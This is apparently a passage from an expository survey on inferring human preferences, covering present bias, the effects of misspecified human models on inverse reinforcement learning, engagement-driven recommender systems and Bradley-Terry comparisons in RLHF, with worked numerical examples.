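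A day that required an effort of 3 would distinguish them, because only the person without present bias would file. But to draw this conclusion, the observer would have to know that the person expects tomorrow's effort to average 3.8. According to Mahajan and colleagues, Heidhues and Strack (2021) show what researchers can identify about people with partial foresight if the researchers observe both the probability of finishing a task and the value of continuing without finishing it. Martinez and colleagues adapted this model to the filing of tax returns and, assuming that δ was 1, found a noticeable present bias.

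### Paying for fewer options

A consistent planner who resists temptation easily has no reason to pay to remove an option. Paying to do so is therefore evidence that a person is present-biased or finds it hard to resist temptation, unless they paid by mistake. Refusing to pay is much weaker evidence of consistency, because a present-biased person may not foresee their own behaviour, or may be unsure what they will need and want to keep their options open.

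The experiments give conflicting results about who wants commitment. In Augenblick and colleagues' experiment on dividing up work, people with a stronger estimated present bias wanted it more. Among Sadoff and colleagues' grocery shoppers, the more inconsistent people were less likely to accept it. Mahajan and colleagues offered households a net with two re-treatments included, as an alternative to buying re-treatments later. They expected this contract to appeal to sophisticated households, but naive households bought it more often.

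One possible explanation for the bed-net result is that naive households fully expect to re-treat their nets, so a contract that includes the treatments looks sensible to them. If so, buying the contract does not show that a household foresees its own weakness, and a researcher who counted every buyer as sophisticated would have misclassified many of these households.

To distinguish present bias from self-control costs, a researcher needs to see both which menu a person prefers and what they choose from the larger one. Suppose a person would pay to have only kale on the menu, but the experimenter sometimes adds a donut. A sophisticated present-biased person should usually choose the donut, whereas a person with self-control costs, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, may choose kale every time. Toussaert (2018), whom Mahajan and colleagues cite, tested that model experimentally.

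Such a test requires random assignment. If everyone received the menu they preferred, the people who paid to remove the donut would never face it, and the researcher could not learn whether they would have resisted.

Observing the same person several times would also help distinguish the explanations. In the earlier menu example, choosing the donut on about five of ten occasions would favour Bénabou and Pycia's explanation, in which the person sometimes gives in, while choosing no donuts would favour Gul and Pesendorfer's. Larger menus can test Gul and Pesendorfer's set-betweenness axiom, which fails if temptations add up.

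### Predicting one's own choices

People may want commitment for several reasons, so asking them to predict their own choices measures foresight more directly. Suppose the person who agrees in advance to do a task for $4, but asks for $5 on the day, predicts the later price beforehand. They would predict $4 if they were naive and $5 if they were sophisticated. If they predict $4.50, they expect a β of 4/4.50, or about 0.89, when their actual β is 0.8, so they foresee their bias but underestimate its size.

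Augenblick and Rabin asked for such predictions in their experiment on paid work, and participants worked less than they had predicted. Strack and Taubinsky report that studies estimating both present bias and people's awareness of it typically find that people are partly aware of it. But if the reward for an accurate prediction is large, a person can use the prediction as a commitment, by predicting a lot of work and then doing it to collect the reward. If the reward is very small, the person may not think carefully about the answer.

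## How wrong the inferred reward is when the model is wrong

Few designers can run tests like these on every user, so many keep a convenient model with one reward function and Boltzmann noise. How much harm this does depends on whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward or a very wrong one.

Nobody can check an inferred reward against a real person's true reward, because the true reward is unknown. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan therefore simulated people whose rewards they had chosen themselves. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state for a fully rational person:

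V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum is over the possible next states s′. The researchers created eight kinds of irrational person by changing one part of this calculation at a time.

| Part of the calculation | Biases |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best action | Boltzmann noise |
| Chances of each outcome | Illusion of control; optimism or pessimism |
| Size of each reward | Prospect bias, which shrinks large gains and losses and gives losses a different weight |
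| Adding up rewards over time | Caring about the best moment instead of the total |
| Weight on the future | A lower discount factor; a fixed planning horizon; hyperbolic discounting |

### The cost of assuming only noise

The simulated people acted in 20 small random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The learner observed up to 30 steps at a time and used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each reward function. Its score was the log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function.

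When the learner wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. This can happen when the learner is confidently wrong. A learner that treats all 64 reward functions as equally likely has a log loss of 4.16, while one that gives the true reward a probability of 0.1% has a loss of 6.9. Whether the learner used the right model mattered far more than which bias the person had.

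A learner can infer the wrong reward if it doesn't account for myopia. Chan and colleagues placed two rewards on a grid of ice with holes in it, one near the walker and one further away. A Boltzmann-rational person would walk to the near reward only if it were worth almost as much as the far one, or more. But someone who plans at most four steps ahead ignores the far reward. If the near reward is worth 1 and the far one 4, this person still walks to the near one, and a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the two are worth about the same. A learner with the right model would infer nothing about the far reward from the walk.

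An imperfect model was enough for the learner to avoid most of the error. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong degree did much better than the Boltzmann learner. Confusing two forms of myopia, a short planning horizon and a low discount factor, also caused less error than ignoring myopia.

### When a bias reveals more than rational choice

A learner with the right model can sometimes infer more from a biased person than from a rational one. On the same icy grid, suppose the far reward is worth 4 and the near one is worth either 1 or nothing. A rational person takes the long way round a hole to the far reward in both cases. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes for the near reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth nothing, so the learner can infer the near reward's value from their route.

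Chan and colleagues found the same effect with a simulated driver merging into a lane between two cars. The learner inferred which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight. The learner's log loss was 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 it would get by treating all four weights as equally likely. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if the weight on speed was high enough, and merged otherwise. The log loss fell to 0.690, about what the learner would get by giving the true weight a probability of one half.

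Random mistakes can also be informative. Suppose one option is better than another by 1, 2 or 3 units. A rational person always takes the better option, so their choices don't show how much better it is. A Boltzmann-rational person with α = 1 takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, so an observer who sees enough choices can tell the three cases apart.

Under naive discounting with k = 1, for example, Alice's walk to the second donut store implies that the café's value is between 15 and 30. A patient walker who went straight to the café would have shown only that it was worth more than the donut's 10.

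In the random environments, every bias except prospect bias had at least one setting that was more informative than rationality, given enough data. Many other settings were less informative, especially extreme ones. Learning more from a biased person than from a rational one also requires a precise model of the bias, though a rough model is often enough to improve on the Boltzmann assumption.

### When a small error in the model stays small

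Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether making a model of a person more accurate always makes the inferred reward more accurate. They measured the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's true policy. This is the average, over the person's actions, of the logarithm of the ratio of each action's true probability to its probability under the model. It is zero if the two policies match.

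The first theorem shows, discouragingly, that a nearly accurate model of a person can still lead the learner to infer the wrong reward. Suppose a person can set the sweetness of a drink anywhere from 0 to 1 and prefers it unsweetened, but is also oddly drawn to a tiny range of settings near 0.97. The range is so narrow that the person almost never lands in it, so a Boltzmann model that assumes a preference for unsweetened drinks describes their behaviour almost perfectly. But if the learner's only observation falls in that range, it will infer that the person prefers very sweet drinks.

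Hong and colleagues prove that such a quirk can exist for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of observations. However small the divergence, the squared error in the inferred reward can be more than half of its maximum possible value. But the quirk has to occur at exactly the actions the learner observed, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

Their second theorem gives a guarantee under two assumptions. The first is that exactly one set of reward parameters, θ*, best fits the observations under the person's true behavioural model. The second is strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downward everywhere at a rate of at least c. This must hold for both the true policy and the learner's model. If θ̃ is the inferred set of parameters, then

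E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average is over the states the person visits, and the expectation is over the random sample of observations. Halving the divergence halves the upper bound on the squared error.

Suppose the only unknown is the gap between how much a person values a donut and how much they value kale, and that this gap lies between −2 and 2. The true gap is 0.85, but having a donut within reach adds a pull of 0.54 unrelated to its value, so the person takes the donut 80% of the time. A Boltzmann model with α = 1 predicts 70% at the true gap, so the learner infers a gap of 1.39 instead. The divergence between the actual choice probabilities and those predicted at the true gap is 0.026, and c is 0.068. Together, these limit the error to 0.87, and the actual error is 0.54.

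Log-concavity fails if raising a reward parameter can make an action less attractive and then more attractive again. In Hong and colleagues' small-grid example, going up is the best move when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

The guarantee can also be too loose to help. If the learner assumes a discount factor γ̃ and the person's is γ*, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most

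2|A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)]

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, this limit is 200. The divergence in the snack example was only 0.026.

Hong and colleagues also tested their result with human data. Ten people played a version of Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate their play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position. It assumed a mixture of near-optimal play and the imitation policy, and its error fell as the imitation policy's share rose.

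This is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number, and each improvement moved its model directly towards the correct model. In practice, an improvement may fix one bias and leave another.

### Wrong noise and wrong discounting

Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for the Boltzmann model, a wrong value of α is the only kind of error that leaves a person's ranking of all possible policies intact. A wrong α changes the size of the gap between donuts and kale but not their order.

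The Boltzmann model tolerates more error if the learner only has to identify the best policy. The person then only needs to take every action sometimes and the best action most often. A person who is more careless in the evening than in the morning meets this condition. The dieter does not, because at the counter they take the donut 80% of the time even if kale is better for them in the long run. A model that assumes strict optimality tolerates no error.

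Errors in the discount factor are more serious, because of a change to the reward function called potential shaping. It adds a term that depends on a number Φ(s) attached to each state:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The change adds γΦ(s′) to the reward for entering state s′ and subtracts Φ(s′) from the reward for leaving it one step later. Someone with discount factor γ discounts the later loss to γΦ(s′), so the two amounts cancel and the person behaves the same way under both reward functions.

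Suppose a person can go straight home, for a reward of 0, or stop at a swimming pool on the way. Getting to the pool has a reward of −4, and swimming and then going home has a reward of 5. Potential shaping with γ = 0.9 and Φ(pool) = 20 adds 18 to the reward for getting to the pool and subtracts 20 from the reward for swimming and then going home.

| Reward function | Getting to the pool | Swimming | Value of stopping, γ = 0.9 | Value of stopping, γ = 0.99 |
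|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −4 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Shaped | 14 | −15 | 0.5 | −0.85 |

If the person's discount factor is 0.9, their choices look the same under either reward function. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 will infer from those choices that stopping is worth 0.5 at 0.99. The true value is 0.95 under the original function and −0.85 under the shaped one. Under the shaped function, an assistant that planned with 0.99 would send the person to the pool when going home was better.

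Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how large such errors can be. They used a distance that is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if the functions rank them in opposite orders. A reward function that treats all policies as equally good is 0.5 away from any function that does not.

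They prove that if potential shaping does not affect a model's predictions, then a learner using that model with any error in the discount factor cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. In the worst case, the learner does no better than if it had inferred that the person was indifferent to everything. The theorem covers optimal and Boltzmann-rational choice with exponential discounting.

Misjudging the chances of outcomes causes the same problem. Suppose an action is thought to lead to one of two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 then have the same average as rewards of 11 and −9, so the person would behave the same way under either pair. If the first outcome in fact has a probability of 0.4, the first pair still averages 1, but the second averages −1.

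Even a small error in the discount factor can reverse the inferred ranking, because shaping can be arbitrarily large. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.901 instead of 0.9, Φ(pool) has to exceed 505 to make going home better. Swimming would then have a reward below −500, and a designer might reasonably rule out such values. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions could avoid some of these results, but the designer must keep the true one among them. Limiting the size of rewards also helps less when the person is almost indifferent, because a small amount of shaping can then reverse the ranking.

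Even when the discount factor is right, the inferred preference can be wrong if a person is nearly indifferent between two options. Someone who slightly prefers donuts to kale might choose donuts 50.1% of the time, while someone with the opposite preference might choose them 49.9% of the time. A tiny error in the observed frequencies can therefore reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that every behavioural model in which choice probabilities change smoothly with rewards has this weakness, including the Boltzmann model.

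### Why the two sets of theorems differ

Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the discount factor have a limited effect, while Skalse and Abate found that they can ruin the inference. The results differ mainly because Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward function, which rules out the ambiguity that potential shaping creates. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have no unique best fit. They also object to measuring error by the squared difference between parameters, because values of 0.01 and −0.01 are close but imply opposite preferences.

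In the pool example, the size of the error depends on what the designer already knows. Suppose the learner knows that getting to the pool has a reward of −4 and must infer only the reward for swimming. If it assumes a discount factor of 0.99 when the person's is 0.9, it infers a reward of 4.55 instead of 5, which is a small error. If both rewards are unknown, the same mistake can lead it to infer rewards with the wrong sign. Hong and colleagues' experiments resemble the first case, since the learner inferred a single number each time.

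Both sets of theorems apply to present bias only to a limited extent. Hong and colleagues model myopia as a lower constant discount factor, which does not produce preference reversals. Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper leaves hyperbolic discounting as an open question. Their later work, described above, covers non-exponential discounting, but it concerns the ambiguity that remains when the learner has the right model.

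### Learning the bias from data

A designer who does not know which bias a person has could try to learn it. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, using a neural network to learn the person's planner from demonstrations on many similar tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot separate the planner from the reward, so the learner needed further information.

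Shah and colleagues considered two settings. In the first, the learner knew the person's rewards on some tasks, so it could learn the person's planner from those tasks and use it to infer rewards on others. In the second, the learner knew no rewards but started by assuming that the person was close to optimal.

The benefit over assuming Boltzmann rationality was very limited. Chan and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues attributed this to the neural network, which planned less reliably than an exact calculation. Chan and colleagues avoided the problem by giving their learner exact models, so their results show how much a designer could gain from a perfect model, not how much current methods achieve.

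A more recent paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), infers rewards from several people who all perform imperfectly, without specifying their biases. The designer sets a limit on how far each person might fall short of the best possible result, and the learner keeps every reward function consistent with all of these limits. Adding another person can narrow this set but never widen it. Kim and colleagues construct cases in which this method can come arbitrarily close to the right answer, while a maximum-entropy learner, which is similar to a Boltzmann learner, has an error that never falls below a fixed size, however good the data.

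A designer could adapt this idea to one inconsistent person by treating their advance orders and their choices at the counter as two demonstrators. In the record of 200 snack choices, donuts make up 20% of the orders and 80% of the counter choices. Suppose the designer states that the orders fall short by at most 0.1 units per choice on average, and the counter choices by at most 1. If kale is better by g, the orders fall short by 0.2g on average, so g is at most 0.5. If the donut is better by h, they fall short by 0.8h, so h is at most 0.125. The limit on the counter choices doesn't tighten either bound.

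The learner therefore concludes that the donut's advantage lies between −0.5 and 0.125. If the designer swaps the two limits, the range becomes −0.125 to 0.5. The stated limits serve as a welfare criterion, because they determine whether the evidence favours the kale or the donut.

### Applying these results to two rewards

Chan and colleagues, Hong and colleagues, and Skalse and Abate all assume that each person has one true reward function, and they measure error as the distance from it. If a person has two reward functions, the designer has to decide which one the learner should recover before measuring error.

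Some of the results also apply when the target is system 2's reward. In the two-reward analysis of the 200 choices, assuming the wrong α rescales both rewards equally, so each system's ranking stays the same. An error in system 1's discount factor distorts the inferred rewards more. Assuming 0.5 when the true value is 0 triples system 2's inferred preference for kale but does not reverse it.

Hong and colleagues' guarantee also applies in principle, but it is of little use when the learner ignores system 1 altogether. With γ₁ = 0, a learner that assumes one reward, noise and no discounting infers a reward difference of zero between the snacks, while system 2's is −1.39. If the true difference could lie anywhere between −2 and 2, the average divergence is 0.42 and c is about 0.008, so the guarantee limits the squared error to at most 100. This bound rules nothing out, because no squared error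 in that range can exceed 16.

The most direct evidence is still Peysakhovich's simulation, in which the single-reward learner wrongly inferred that the walkers liked donuts. The simulation included no walkers with only one reward function, so it doesn't measure the opposite error, inferring a second set of wants in a person who is merely short-sighted. A fuller test would simulate both kinds of people, give each kind of learner the same records, and have the learners estimate the discount factors. It could then compare how much each mistake harms the person when an assistant acts on the inferred reward.

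## Learning what users want from engagement data

Thaler hid the cashews from his guests, and they thanked him. A host who judged only by how fast they were eating would have refilled the bowl. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that online platforms often make the same mistake. Platforms treat more engagement, measured by clicks, likes and viewing time, as a sign that users are getting more of what they want.

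Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, setting aside the common complaint that platforms profit from keeping people online. Such a platform can still make its users worse off, because it observes how long they stay but not how much they benefit.

### The two phases of a session

In the model, a user looks through a stream of items, such as posts or videos. Each item is worth v on average to system 2 while system 2 is interested. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q. Otherwise it loses interest, and later items in the session are worth nothing to it. Each item also takes time that would be worth W if the user spent it on something else.

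In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, system 1 reacts before system 2 can. With probability p, which they call the content's "moreishness", an item appeals to system 1 and the user moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 therefore makes only some of the choices, whereas in Peysakhovich's dual-system model it makes all of them and loses utility when it overrides system 1.

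A session starts with a useful phase. The user sees one item, then a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. Each item gives the user a net gain of v − W. System 1 makes no difference in this phase, because system 2 would have continued anyway.

A compulsive phase may follow once system 2 has had enough. The user sees one more item with probability p, another with probability p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p) items. Each of these costs W and brings nothing. Adding the two phases gives

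expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 foresees the compulsive phase, so the user stays away altogether if system 2's expected utility is negative. Kleinberg and colleagues also use system 2's utility as their welfare criterion.

With W = 1, different kinds of content give the following results.

| Content | v | q | p | Expected length | Expected utility |
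|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds system 2's interest for longer | 2 | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More compulsive | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| On the point of driving the user away | 2 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Longer but less valuable | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

### Why longer sessions are ambiguous

Suppose the platform tries a new ranking and the average session grows from 5 items to 9. Utility may have risen from 5 to 9 or fallen from 5 to 1, and the average session length would be 9 items either way.

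A platform could separate these two cases by looking at the full distribution of session lengths. One-item sessions make up 11% of the total when q = 8/9 and p = 0, but only 4% when both are 0.8. This does not work in general, because swapping p and q leaves the probability of every session length unchanged. If v is 4, content with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 gives a utility of 14, while content with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8 gives a utility of 2, yet both produce the same distribution of session lengths, with an average of 6 items.

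If the platform keeps q at 0.8 and makes its content steadily more compulsive, sessions lengthen until p reaches 5/6, when the average session is 10 items long and utility is zero. If p rises any further, the user quits, and engagement drops from its highest level to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

Engagement can mislead even when system 1 plays no part. Someone who wants to fix a tap may need only one short video, but a long series that reveals the method slowly would keep them watching longer, as in the last row of the table. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is not the most useful, it is either more moreish than the most useful content or holds system 2's interest for longer while giving less value per item.

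More compulsive content can be better for users, because what appeals to system 1 may also be more enjoyable for system 2. Suppose the value of an item is 2 + p, with q still at 0.8. Utility then rises from 5 at p = 0 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55, and falls after that. The user quits when p passes about 0.9, by which time sessions average more than 14 items. A platform that pursued engagement would help its users until p reached 0.55, but it could not tell from session lengths when to stop increasing p.

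### What else a platform could measure

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users after a session how satisfied they are, then checking whether longer sessions are more satisfying. In the first case with 9-item sessions, where p = 0, utility rises by 1 with every extra item. In the compulsive case, where p and q are both 0.8, the average utility is 1 regardless of session length. More generally, satisfaction eventually rises with length if q is greater than p, and eventually falls if p is greater than q. Surveys can therefore distinguish cases that session lengths alone cannot, if people's answers reflect system 2's utility.

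A platform could also ask how long people wanted to stay. In the compulsive case they wanted 5 items and saw 9, and the gap of 4 implies that p is 0.8. But minimizing this gap would be a poor goal, because the gap is zero for someone who never visits, and in the example where value rises with p, the user is best off with some regretted viewing.

The number of visitors is another clue, because people differ in what else they could do with their time. Suppose W is spread evenly across the population from 0.5 to 2, and items are worth 2. If p = 0, everyone visits, whether q is 0.8 or 8/9. If p and q are both 0.8, only people with W below 1.11 visit, or about 41% of the population. Raising p from 0 to 0.8 while q stays at 0.8 therefore makes sessions longer, but reduces the average number of items viewed across the whole population from 5 to 3.7 per person. This test works only if people correctly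 predict how a visit will go and can act on that prediction.

Suggested breaks give system 2 a chance to leave. In the compulsive case, users see 4 of every 9 items after they have had enough, so many would leave at a break. If p = 0, a break would change little. Autoplay has the opposite effect. If a platform finds that autoplay lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. That conclusion depends on the designer being right about how autoplay affects people.

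### Inferring utility from return visits

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user either visits or stays away. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) let the rate of visits vary with the user's past experience. They propose that a useful session keeps bringing the user back for a long time, while the effect of one that was merely hard to stop soon fades.

They use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. The rate of visits at time t is

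μ + Σ [α₁β₁ exp(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂ exp(−β₂(t − t′))]

The sum runs over all past visits t′, and μ is the rate of visits that happen regardless of past visits. A session triggers an average of α₁ further visits through system 1 and α₂ through system 2. Each α depends on how well the items in the session match a hidden profile of the user, one for moreishness and one for utility. β₁ and β₂ are the rates at which these effects fade, with β₁ greater than β₂.

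Agarwal and colleagues' simulations use decay rates of β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. If time is measured in days, and a purely moreish session and a purely useful one each trigger 0.4 further visits on average, the moreish session raises the visit rate by 1.6 per day immediately afterwards and the useful one raises it by 0.4. A day later, the moreish session adds only 0.03 per day, while the useful one still adds 0.15. A learner that fits both curves can infer how moreish and how useful a session was.

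Agarwal and colleagues prove that the learner recovers both profiles with enough data. The proof requires that the two effects fade at different speeds, that the platform already knows each item's features, and that the user sees a wide enough variety of items. It also requires that what the user sees does not depend on when they visited before. A feed that adapts after each visit breaks this condition. The learner can use the data to separate the fast-fading effect from the slow-fading one, but it treats the slow one as "utility" only because the designer assumed so.

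In the simulations in *System-2 Recommenders*, recommending by the inferred utility profile achieved the highest utility possible. Recommending by engagement achieved little more than half as much once moreishness and utility were even slightly opposed. But one experiment used about a million sessions from a single simulated user, which a person who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling the records of similar users, which assumes the platform can already tell who is similar.

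Their model also leaves out long-term addiction, in which people keep returning whatever their experience. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) simulated such users in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*. Each user has one reward function and a habit, rather than two sets of wants, and acts on a weighted average of planned and stored values, like the players in Daw and colleagues' game. When most content was addictive and the recommender maximised engagement, most of these users settled into compulsive use. Their return visits would then suggest high utility even though they were overusing the platform.

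Livella and colleagues' remedy pairs a module that promotes engagement with one that is rewarded when users avoid content and penalized when sessions run long. In simulations, compulsive use fell when each module learned only from its own recommendations, but many users eventually left. More users settled into moderate use when both modules learned from every interaction. Categories such as "addicted" were defined by the model.

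### Recommending to people who give in to temptation

Even if a platform knew exactly which items were good for a user, recommending them might not help. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) recall that one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do.

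Their model gives each item an enrichment u, which is its real value to the user, and a temptation v, which is its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest

λu + (1 − λ)v

where λ is the weight on enrichment. The options include something outside the platform as well as what the platform recommends. The following invented values use λ = 0.25.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
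|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 10 | 1 | 3.25 |
| Popular-science show | 6 | 5 | 5.25 |
| Scrolling through another app | 1 | 6 | 4.75 |
| Studying for an exam | 12 | 2 | 4.5 |

Suppose the user's alternative is scrolling through another app. If the platform recommends the documentary, the user scrolls instead and gets an enrichment of 1. The popular-science show is less enriching than the documentary but tempting enough that the user watches it, so recommending it raises the user's enrichment to 6. If the alternative is studying, recommending the same show would lower the user's enrichment from 12 to 6. In that case, the platform does better to recommend nothing, or to recommend the documentary, which the user will turn down.

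Anwar and colleagues prove that the best policy recommends, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment after accounting for the user's likely choice. The proof assumes that the platform knows everything except which alternative the user has at that moment. In practice, the platform has to estimate enrichment and temptation by comparing choices with ratings. This method depends on the assumption that people give enrichment more weight when they rate an item than when they choose it.

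For example, if the weight on enrichment is 0.25 in choices and 0.75 in ratings, the documentary has a choice score of 3.25 and a rating score of 7.75. Only an enrichment of 10 and a temptation of 1 produce both scores. If the two weights were equal, the ratings would add no information, and the learner could not separate enrichment from temptation. The platform also needs to know how enriching the alternatives are on average, which Anwar and colleagues propose to measure with short surveys.

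In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, this method gave users more enrichment than recommending by enrichment, temptation, ratings or clicks alone. When the platform's items were better for users than the alternatives, recommending by clicks worked better than recommending by ratings, because it kept users away from those alternatives.

Anwar and colleagues also used MovieLens, a dataset of 32 million film ratings. It does not record which films people could choose from, so they simulated those choices, assumed that ratings reflect enrichment alone, and fitted their model to the result. They then tested their method on simulated users who chose according to the fitted model. It again performed best, but the test cannot show whether real viewers choose this way.

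### Leaving the work to the user

Users can also try to train the algorithm by ignoring content they do not want to see again. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out when this is worthwhile. In the model, system 2 decides whether to engage with an item, system 1 decides for how long, and the algorithm maximises total engagement.

Suppose a music service can play calm songs, worth 10 each to someone who is working, or a favourite singer's songs, worth 8 because they are distracting. The singer's songs hold everyone's attention for longer, and enough other listeners want them that the service plays them by default. To get calm music, the listener has to refuse a song worth 8 now in return for a gain of 2 on each later song. Shirali shows that this pays only if the listener's planning horizon, measured in interactions, is longer than

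r(calm) / [r(calm) − r(singer)] = 10 / (10 − 8) = 5

A listener whose horizon is below the threshold plays whatever the service offers. The threshold rises as the two rewards get closer, and reaches 10 if the singer's songs are worth 9.

A button that signals disinterest makes steering easier, even if pressing it takes some effort, because the listener can send the signal and still enjoy some of the singer's songs. If these songs hold attention twice as long as calm ones and pressing the button takes 1 unit of effort, the horizon required for steering falls from 5 to 3.5. These results assume that listeners know their own rewards and that the algorithm models their strategies correctly.

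Steering also makes preferences harder to learn. A far-sighted listener refuses songs worth 8 to them, and a learner that assumed listeners refuse only songs they dislike would infer that this listener dislikes the singer.

### Engagement compared with what people say they want

Field evidence suggests that engagement and stated preference differ. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological feed. The algorithm amplified emotional tweets and tweets hostile to political opponents, which users said made them feel worse about those opponents. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected.

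Lerman (2026) offers an explanation in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*. Fast reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more frequent and vary less from person to person, so an algorithm trained to predict behaviour will learn mostly about system 1. Lerman argues for this claim but does not measure it, though research on X (formerly Twitter) is consistent with it. According to Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees With You*, the better X's algorithm gets at reading users' behaviour, the further their feeds drift from the values they say they hold.

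*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) asked young adults to put together their own news feeds. These feeds resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than randomly ordered feeds did, so in this study engagement was a worse guide to stated preferences than chance. The engagement-maximising feed also gave trustworthy sources less priority near the top.

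Stated preferences also have faults. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have reinforced echo chambers by showing people less from the other side. By contrast, the young adults' news feeds exposed them to opposing views about as much as the engagement-based feed did. One possible reason is that 30% of the people interviewed were political independents.

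The answers also depend on how researchers ask. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) built feeds from interviews about what people wanted to see. Participants preferred these feeds to a baseline 48% of the time and preferred the baseline 29% of the time. When other participants set up their feeds through a structured manual process, 33% of ratings favoured the new feed and 28% favoured the baseline. A settings page may therefore miss much of what people would say they want in a conversation.

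People may also ask for things they will not use, like the unwatched DVD. A curated feed records what someone wants to have read, but researchers cannot tell whether that person would read it without observing them use the feed for weeks. Shoppers in a study by Sadoff and colleagues similarly exchanged vegetables they had ordered.

A feed can change the people who use it, so neither their engagement nor their stated preferences are a fixed target. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. A survey at the end of the experiment would have recorded preferences that the algorithm had helped to form.

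## Pairwise comparisons from a person whose values conflict

Companies that train chatbots can ask people to compare answers instead of inferring what they want from viewing time. Nathan Lambert's online RLHF Book describes the standard recipe for RLHF. A company first trains a language model to follow instructions. It then collects comparisons and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred answers higher scores. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the first model towards answers that score well.

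The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Here r is the score, and training fits the scores to the recorded comparisons. This is the Boltzmann formula for two options with α = 1, so Bradley-Terry is a single-reward model in which all inconsistency is noise.

If someone picks A over B 52% of the time, the formula gives the two options scores only 0.08 apart, because a nearly even split can only mean nearly equal scores. But the person may find the choice agonising, or may firmly prefer A when alert and B when tired. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions, including that one number determines each preference, and notes that real preferences often violate them.

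### How much training still relies on the formula

Comparisons make up a smaller part of training than they did in early 2023. The RLHF Book now treats preference tuning as one of three main methods, alongside imitating good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks a program can check, such as mathematics. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another language model scores. *CDRRM* (2026) reports a shift towards reward models that write critiques.

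*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) reports that developers still typically use a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. Direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model, usually relies on the same formula.

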